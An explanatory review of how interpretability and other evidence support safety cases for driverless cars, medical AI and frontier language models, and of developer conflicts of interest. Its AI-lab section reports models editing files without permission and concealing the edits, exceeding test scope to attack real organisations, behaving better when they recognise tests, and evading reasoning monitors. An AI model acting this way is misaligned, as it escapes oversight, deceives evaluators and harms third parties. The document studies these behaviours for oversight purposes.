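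This finding matters for safety because distant pedestrians appear small in an image, and a network that represented small figures quite differently might need separate tests for them. The finding does not show that the network detects small figures reliably, because a detector may represent a leg consistently at every size and still fail to report the person.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used such concepts more directly in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*. They wrote rules for how concepts should relate to a detector's output, for example that a visible body part should belong to a detected person. The network breaks this rule if its internal activity indicates an arm but the detector finds no person. They found that monitoring for violations could reveal detection errors.

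This moves interpretability from Burton's second category to the third. A developer could measure how many missed pedestrians the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm, and an assessor could repeat the test without accepting any theory of how the network works. The assessor would still need to know how often the detector and the monitor fail together. Both depend on the same internal activity, so both will miss a pedestrian who has no effect on that activity, though a separate radar might still detect them.

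### What operators publish

Companies that run driverless vehicles publish much less about their models than the SMIRK team did. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, described its safety-case method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The method's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it covers hazards from the vehicle's equipment, driving behaviour and operation in service. The paper explains how Waymo builds and reviews a safety case but does not contain the full case or its evidence.

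Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with five claims, that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The framework divides these into narrower claims that readers can examine for gaps. But readers need the test results to judge whether the trucks are proficient, and Aurora has mostly kept those private.

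Such documents show how a company organises its argument and what it is willing to say in public, but not how much its confidential safety case relies on interpretability. Engineers at either company may use internal analyses every day to find faults, and an assessor may have read them. But a reader cannot assume that this evidence exists just because a framework allows for it.

Waymo's crash data are more informative because they measure harm directly. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, a statistically significant difference. Outsiders can check part of this work, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must file.

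The comparison cannot show that the vehicles' death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, because 56.7 million miles are too few by the mileage calculation given earlier. The human figures also depend on estimates of how many minor crashes go unreported. The result combines successive versions of the software and may not hold in a new city or in snow. The crash rate does not reveal which cues the vehicles rely on, so interpretability might help to judge whether good results will carry over to new conditions. Waymo could collect crash data only after it put vehicles on the road, so a company seeking its first approval cannot offer such data.

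### Explanations from end-to-end driving models

Developers of end-to-end systems make the boldest public claims about explanation, perhaps because regulators such as Japan's worry most about these systems. In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving in ordinary language and answers questions about it. Wayve followed it in 2024 with LINGO-2, a single model that both drives and comments. A passenger might read, for example, that the car is slowing for a cyclist. Wayve has presented such commentary as a way to make its systems easier to understand and trust.

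NVIDIA has published some evidence on whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path. Further training improved the consistency between its stated reasoning and its actions by 37%. This is useful evidence, because a model that writes that it will stop and then drives on is plainly unreliable. But consistency doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the action. A model may write that it is stopping for a pedestrian and then stop, when it is really responding to the brake lights of the car in front. Training for consistency could make such a mistake harder to notice, much as developers can train attribution methods to agree without making any of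 them more accurate.

Aurora argues for a different design it calls "verifiable AI", which combines learned components with explicit rules, such as a requirement to yield to emergency vehicles. Aurora says this makes the system easier to check than a single end-to-end model. Like Rudin's readable models, such rules need no separate explanation, but they still depend on learned perception, so the rule about yielding has no effect if the network fails to recognise an ambulance.

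An assessor can test a spoken or written explanation in a simulator by changing what it mentions. If the explanation is that the car is slowing for a cyclist, the assessor can remove the cyclist, leave everything else in place and run the scene again. If the car slows just as much, the explanation was wrong. The assessor could repeat this test on several hundred scenes of their choosing to measure how often the car's explanations are wrong, rather than rely on the manufacturer's claim that the car can explain itself.

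## How AI laboratories use internal evidence in their own risk reports

AI laboratories have put feature analysis to more practical use than medicine or motoring has. Anthropic uses it in published assessments of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. In the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that risk to be very low but not fully negligible. The company now expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Like safety cases, these reports contain claims, arguments and evidence, but the company that writes them also decides whether to release the model.

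### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before release. The report must explain in detail why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Loss of human control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

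The code comes close to requiring signatories to write a safety case, but they need not include interpretability findings. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on models with planted faults. Signatories must also try to prevent a model from deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Internal evidence could help with that, but they may use other means.

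California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk but lets developers choose what evidence to use. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

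Anthropic writes its risk reports mainly to meet its Responsible Scaling Policy. Interpretability played a small part in the February 2026 *Risk Report*. One of the report's claims was that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not undermine the tests of its alignment. "Exploratory interpretability investigations" were one of seven lines of support for that claim.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

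Two months later, Anthropic used an internal experiment for a more specific purpose in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The update covers whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether monitoring and security would stop it. Tests before release help answer the first question, but a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, just as more X-rays of patients with chest drains would not reveal that a classifier relies on the drain.

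Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress directions in a model's internal activity that represent its recognition of a test, then ran automated audits of its behaviour. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have become worse.

Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

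Anthropic relies more heavily on its staff's experience of using the model for real work, where there is no test to recognise. It concluded from this experience and the suppression experiment that test recognition was unlikely to have undermined its assessment. But staff rarely put a model in extreme or hostile situations, so the company relies on audits for those, and the suppression experiment is its main check on the audits. It calls the experiment's result "some evidence" that the model does not hide bad behaviour in such situations, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect this kind of misalignment. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

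The inference could fail if the suppressed directions capture only part of the model's recognition of tests, or if the model also stores the same information elsewhere. The increase in cooperation with misuse shows that the intervention had some effect, but general damage to the model might also cause that increase. Suppressing random directions by the same amount would help to distinguish general damage from the specific effect of suppressing test recognition.

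In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a model with a planted flaw. They trained the model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its code when it believed it was being tested. Suppressing that belief made the model write code as it did in normal use. Anthropic cites the study as general support but says nobody has shown that it applies to Anthropic's own setting. The planted habit was also simple and harmless, and a model that had learned to hide dangerous behaviour might represent tests differently.

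The strength of the evidence depends on how often suppression would expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests. Suppose 10% of models have this flaw, and sound models always pass the experiment. If suppression exposes half of the flawed models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to 5.3%. If it exposes a tenth of them, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Anthropic's result is compatible with either exposure rate.

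The same update gives such rates for one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads other models' outputs and written reasoning. It flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. These rates give readers a rough idea of how strongly the absence of a flag counts as evidence against misconduct, though the artificial examples may not resemble real misconduct.

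### Other internal analyses of Mythos Preview

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Internal features associated with concealment and manipulation were active during such episodes.

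This finding helped to characterise a fault by suggesting that the model represented its actions as deceptive, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But Anthropic already had behavioural evidence of the fault, and staff noticed the most worrying early behaviour while using the model, not through its evaluations. The feature labels also need checking, because a "concealment" feature might respond just as strongly when a model writes a detective story or explains how burglars avoid alarms. Even if the label were wrong, the record of the hidden edits would still justify retraining the model.

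According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate a model's internal activity into readable text, to audit Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 before release. In simulated blackmail and destructive coding tests, the text sometimes indicated that a model had recognised that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed this, so the finding revealed a weakness in the tests.

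Researchers tested whether Mythos Preview hides information in the wording of its reasoning, where human readers would not notice it. They replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer. This is good evidence that the model did not depend on a hidden code for those problems. It does not show that the written reasoning is complete, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of how it reasons. The company also discovered that, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the written reasoning to the programs that assign rewards. It does not know whether this taught the model to write reasoning that looks better to a grader.

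Training a model on a measure can make the measure useless. If developers reward a model whenever a probe classifies it as honest, the model may learn to get that classification without becoming honest. Anthropic says that it does not train its models against monitors of their internal activity, which helps keep those monitors useful.

### How the August 2026 argument fits together

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a more formal argument. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company used only internally. It considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

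The argument divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to expect. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in narrower circumstances. For each type:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

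Eight claims then support a low estimate of the total.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results on tests of hidden reasoning, secret-keeping and covert action |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed incidents, which seemed to be attempts to complete tasks |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, checks on training, and the alignment assessment |
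| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the arguments for claim 3, and limits on what models can do |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and the company's response to incidents |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Similar safeguards, with less confidence |
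| 7. The eight pathways cover the important threats | The company's search for other pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of planting a fault undetected, and few people's having a motive |

Internal evidence matters most to claims 1 and 3. Both depend on tests, so Anthropic must consider whether the models recognised that they were being tested. A model with strong covert abilities could deliberately fail a test of those abilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the NLA evidence offers some reassurance on this point. It therefore supports the test results. Most of the other claims rest on behaviour, experience with earlier models, and monitoring.

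However, Anthropic defines misalignment in terms of a model's internal computations. It calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical or illegal. Anthropic allows that this understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist. Because nobody can yet inspect these computations thoroughly, Anthropic has to infer most of its claims about them from behaviour.

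Several of the other claims depend on claim 1. If models could act covertly, a lack of suspicious behaviour would be weaker evidence that they are aligned, and monitoring would be more likely to fail. In an invented example, Anthropic is 95% sure of claim 1. If the claim is true, there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, and safeguards fail to stop it 20% of the time. If the claim is false, those figures are 10% and 90%. The total chance of unstopped misalignment is then 0.64%, and about 70% of that comes from the 5% chance that claim 1 is false. The example shows why better evidence for claim 1 could be more useful than further evidence for the other claims.

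Mowshowitz broadly accepts several of the claims but objects to how Anthropic treats test recognition. A dangerously misaligned model has more reason than a harmless one to behave differently in tests, so test recognition undermines the assessment most when the model is dangerous. A model could also be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and Anthropic would class this misalignment as context-dependent and therefore less dangerous. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice warning signs. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, after similar problems at OpenAI.

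Anthropic says one limitation of the argument is that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. It says the claims together would support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic later attributed that uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What METR concluded

In October, METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

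They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the rating but little of the argument for it. An approver who agreed would have little reason to treat the internal evidence as decisive. They would also need to reconsider their decision for each more capable model, because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as capabilities grow. Evidence that a model is aligned could in principle remain valid despite that growth, which is why developers want interpretability to provide it.

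### How recognising a test affects behaviour

Anthropic designed its suppression experiment for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. An incident in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests shows that a model can also behave worse when it recognises one. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

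In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

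Internal evidence that a model recognises a test is hard to interpret, because a readout that means "this is a test" might reflect a sincere belief or part of a convenient excuse. If the model behaves worse when it thinks its targets are simulated, suppressing that thought could make it look safer than it is in real use, where it may mistake real targets for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

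For newer models, Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test seems to influence their behaviour. An automated investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked test recognition to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how, or how much, recognition changed those choices. A regulator cannot tell from the 43% figure alone whether the audit results are too favourable.

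*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that measured, from behaviour alone, how telling a model it is in a test affects cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. A developer could use interpretability readouts to find the tests that a model recognises, then change the cues in those tests to see how its behaviour responds.

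### Other laboratories' reports

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also study their models' internals, but their published safety arguments have relied more on the models' capabilities, behaviour and written reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, describes tests of whether the model could act stealthily and understand its own situation well enough to undermine human control. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (2026) classes this as an inability argument, the simplest way to argue that a model is safe. Such an argument does not require the developer to know what the model would prefer to do. METR accepted Anthropic's low rating for much the same reason.

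OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring the reasoning that its models write before they act. Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but a model may leave things out or learn to write in ways that evade the monitor. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous model and, in some tests, was better able to evade such monitors.

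The laboratories' studies of test recognition also disagree. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found that reasoning about being tested made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a test of ability. Anthropic's suppression result therefore cannot replace an experiment on another company's model, or perhaps even one on a different type of test.

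In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described their move away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards methods that measurably help with particular safety problems. They wanted researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods on the same task, as the team had done when it compared sparse autoencoders with an ordinary probe.

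### What Anthropic expects of its tools

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

Lindsey was more optimistic about translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. A developer's safety case could likewise present the monitors as an additional safeguard, backed by their detection and false-alarm rates.

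In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that developers will eventually be able to examine a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as for more ordinary weaknesses. They would treat any problem through training and then examine the model again, much as a doctor might use MRI scans before and after treatment. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

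Amodei mainly argues that a model capable of deception could conceal its aims from people who see only what it says and does. Behavioural tests may never settle whether such a model is safe, so a reliable internal test would be valuable even if it were expensive. This is a strong reason to develop interpretability tools, but it does not mean they will be ready in time. Amodei noted that researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

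Amodei cited the blind audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, in which some teams used interpretability tools productively, as evidence of practical progress. A future trial could measure the tools' contribution more clearly by giving them to a random half of the teams and including some models with no hidden objective.

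## Evidence on conflicts of interest in developer-produced safety evidence

AI laboratories, vehicle makers and device manufacturers produce most of the evidence that others use to judge their products. Nobody has properly measured how much this biases their interpretability findings. Few studies address the question directly, and none appears to have compared developers' findings with independent findings about the same models. The closest measurements come from drug trials, radiology software and pollution audits.

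### What is known about interpretability research itself

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, contains one of the most direct statements on the subject. It says companies have made significant advances but publish more selectively than academics, often have financial conflicts of interest and may offer limited transparency. It gives no figures for these claims.

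The review does give an example of somebody overstating the field's progress for commercial reasons. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The review calls this false and describes the real progress as modest. The firm was an investor lobbying against regulation, not a developer reporting an experiment, so the episode is weak evidence about the quality of laboratories' own research.

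In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) measured how common conflicts of interest are in natural language processing research. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Under their definition, a conflict exists whether or not anybody acts on it, so these figures do not show that the results were biased. The field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although its journals did.

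A company can mislead readers without publishing anything false. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that a company can publish a product's real benefits and leave out its harms, or publish a study that missed a harm by chance. Outsiders can rarely detect this without the company's internal records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes Microsoft for never publishing an explanation of why its Bing Chat assistant misbehaved in 2023. Similarly, a regulator who receives ten reassuring heat maps from a company cannot tell whether it also made forty worrying ones.

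### Sponsorship in drug and device trials

Most reports of clinical trials name the funder, so medical researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined earlier comparisons between manufacturer-sponsored studies and those with other funding. It included 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

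The risk ratios in the table show how often each outcome occurred in sponsored studies relative to other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
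| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence for this ratio as moderate, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low. The figure for harms would matter most to a safety case but is too uncertain to show whether sponsored studies lean in either direction.

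Poor methods do not explain the difference. On most standard measures of bias, the sponsored studies did as well as the others, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A regulator who checked only a study's methods would therefore miss the tendency toward favourable results. That tendency might come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative, or from leaving some trials unpublished. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when a product already looks promising, which would produce favourable results without any bias. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an industry bias exists.

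The explanation matters because the same ratio can leave the evidence intact or badly weaken it. Suppose 50 of 100 products are sound, and independent studies favour 35 of the sound products and 10 of the flawed ones. A product with a favourable result then has a 22% chance of being flawed. With a ratio of 1.27, sponsored studies would favour about 57 products instead of 45. If the extra 12 were split between sound and flawed products in the same 35-to-10 proportion, the chance of a flaw would stay at 22%. If all 12 were flawed, it would rise to 39%.

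*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern among 409 widely cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. They favoured the sponsor about as often whether or not the full protocol was available. A published protocol lets readers check whether the researchers followed it, but the sponsor may have designed a trial that its product was likely to pass.

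These figures probably indicate the direction of bias in interpretability research, but not its size. Analysts of a clinical trial usually have to report outcomes they named in advance, whereas somebody analysing a neural network can choose among many methods, settings and examples. That freedom could make the bias larger. Mistaken findings may also go uncorrected for longer, because doctors may eventually notice that a drug does not work, while nobody may ever discover that a heat map misrepresented a classifier.

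### Commercial radiology software

Radiology software is closer to the X-ray classifier, though the evidence about it concerns performance, not explanations. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products on sale in Europe. They found none for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, of which 116 (49%) were independent, meaning the vendor had not helped fund or write them.

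*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the first survey with the same main title, covered 173 products up to March 2023. The share with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% to 66%. Of the 421 papers added since the first survey, 45% were independent of the vendor, down from 49%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the papers in either survey examined effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. The rest mostly measured accuracy or technical feasibility.

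The surveys show that buyers often depend on the vendor for published evidence, but not that vendors' results are too favourable. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared industry-funded studies with other studies of software that finds broken bones on X-rays. In industry-funded studies, the software detected 94% of fractures and correctly cleared 86% of images without one. In the other studies, the figures were 89% and 90%.

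Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a fracture, the rates from the funded studies would mean 188 fractures found and 112 false alarms, compared with 178 found and 80 false alarms at the rates from the other studies. A company that advertised only the fractures found would give a flattering impression, because the funded studies also had more false alarms. Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and only four funded studies contributed to them.

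The studies also used different methods to establish which patients had fractures. Two of the unfunded studies used CT scans, which can reveal fractures that are invisible on an ordinary X-ray, and reported the lowest detection rates, 42% and 72%. This harder test could explain much of the apparent effect of funding. However, a sponsor that can choose the reference standard can pick an easier one, and may have sound practical reasons to do so. Developers of interpretability methods have the same choice when they decide whether to compare a heat map with a radiologist's outline or with a flaw they have planted.

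### An experiment with environmental auditors

All of these comparisons are observational, so sponsored and independent studies may differ in other ways. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an outside firm measure their emissions and report to the regulator each year.

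Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports, but it largely ignored the reports because it did not believe them. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had never taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

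| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

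To check how honest auditors were under the existing system, the researchers also had the colleges remeasure pollution at some of the factories still using that system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported only 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories as just below the limit, where a reading would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good, but the true share in that range was 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

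The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to improve.

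The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

The lesson about incentives applies well to product approval. European device makers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. Most interpretability findings are even less independent, because the developer does the analysis itself. Outside evaluators of language models are not fully independent either, since organisations such as METR depend on the laboratories for access.

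This method of checking applies less easily to interpretability findings. A second team can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney, but if it runs the same attribution method on the same classifier, it will get much the same heat map even if the map is unfaithful. The checkers would need a question with a measurable answer, such as how far the classifier's score falls when they edit the chest drain out of a random sample of X-rays. They would also need the skill to do this, and far fewer people can analyse a neural network than can measure smoke.

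### Cruise, Boeing and PIP

Official inquiries have examined several cases in which authorities relied on a company's account of its own product, or on an assessor the company paid. These cases show in some detail how information failed to reach the people who needed it. They became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such arrangements fail.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying it had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and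 it separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that its leaders had not set out to deceive regulators. It found that they had planned to show a video of the crash without explaining it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and staff did not say aloud that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Even on this more charitable account, the regulators lacked the most important fact. Investigators could eventually compare the video with the company's reports because the video existed independently of the company's interpretation. They may have no such record to check if a laboratory discards an unfavourable probe or heat map.

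Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates the risk of a regulator delegating technical work to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

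Staff of the House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had evidence it did not share. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived potential "undue pressure".

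The Boeing case is the closest of the three to interpretability work. The experts had real expertise and full access, and many presumably did their jobs well, but the regulator did not know enough to ask about MCAS, the component that mattered. A regulator who relies on a laboratory to say which internal features are worth examining is in a similar position. The AI case is harder in one respect, because Boeing's engineers could state exactly what MCAS was designed to do, whereas nobody designs the features inside a neural network.

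The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had assessed documents that described an approved gel. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

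The Court ruled in 2017 that European law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU's Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years.

PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, which may be rare. Researchers have shown that a developer could also tamper with a model to make its explanations look harmless. A more ordinary risk is that a company analyses one version of a model and sells another, perhaps after a routine update. An assessor can check for this more easily with software than with silicone, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the analysed model file with that of the product on sale. A match would show that the heat maps came from the model on sale, but not that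 they were faithful to it.

### The case for developers

Developers have good replies to these concerns. They know their systems best, they have the computers and staff, and for the most capable language models only they have full access to the weights and training data. An independent academic who studies a smaller model may have no financial interest but still learn nothing about the product. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored medical studies were no worse than others on most measures of methodological quality. A rule excluding developers' interpretability research would also discard much of the best work in the field.

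Developers also want to understand their own models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that better interpretability could help companies design more useful systems and recruit technical staff. It also notes a disincentive, which is that companies may fear that progress in interpretability will hasten burdensome rules that depend on it. Understanding a model also matters less to a company once it has finished the model and needs approval to sell it.

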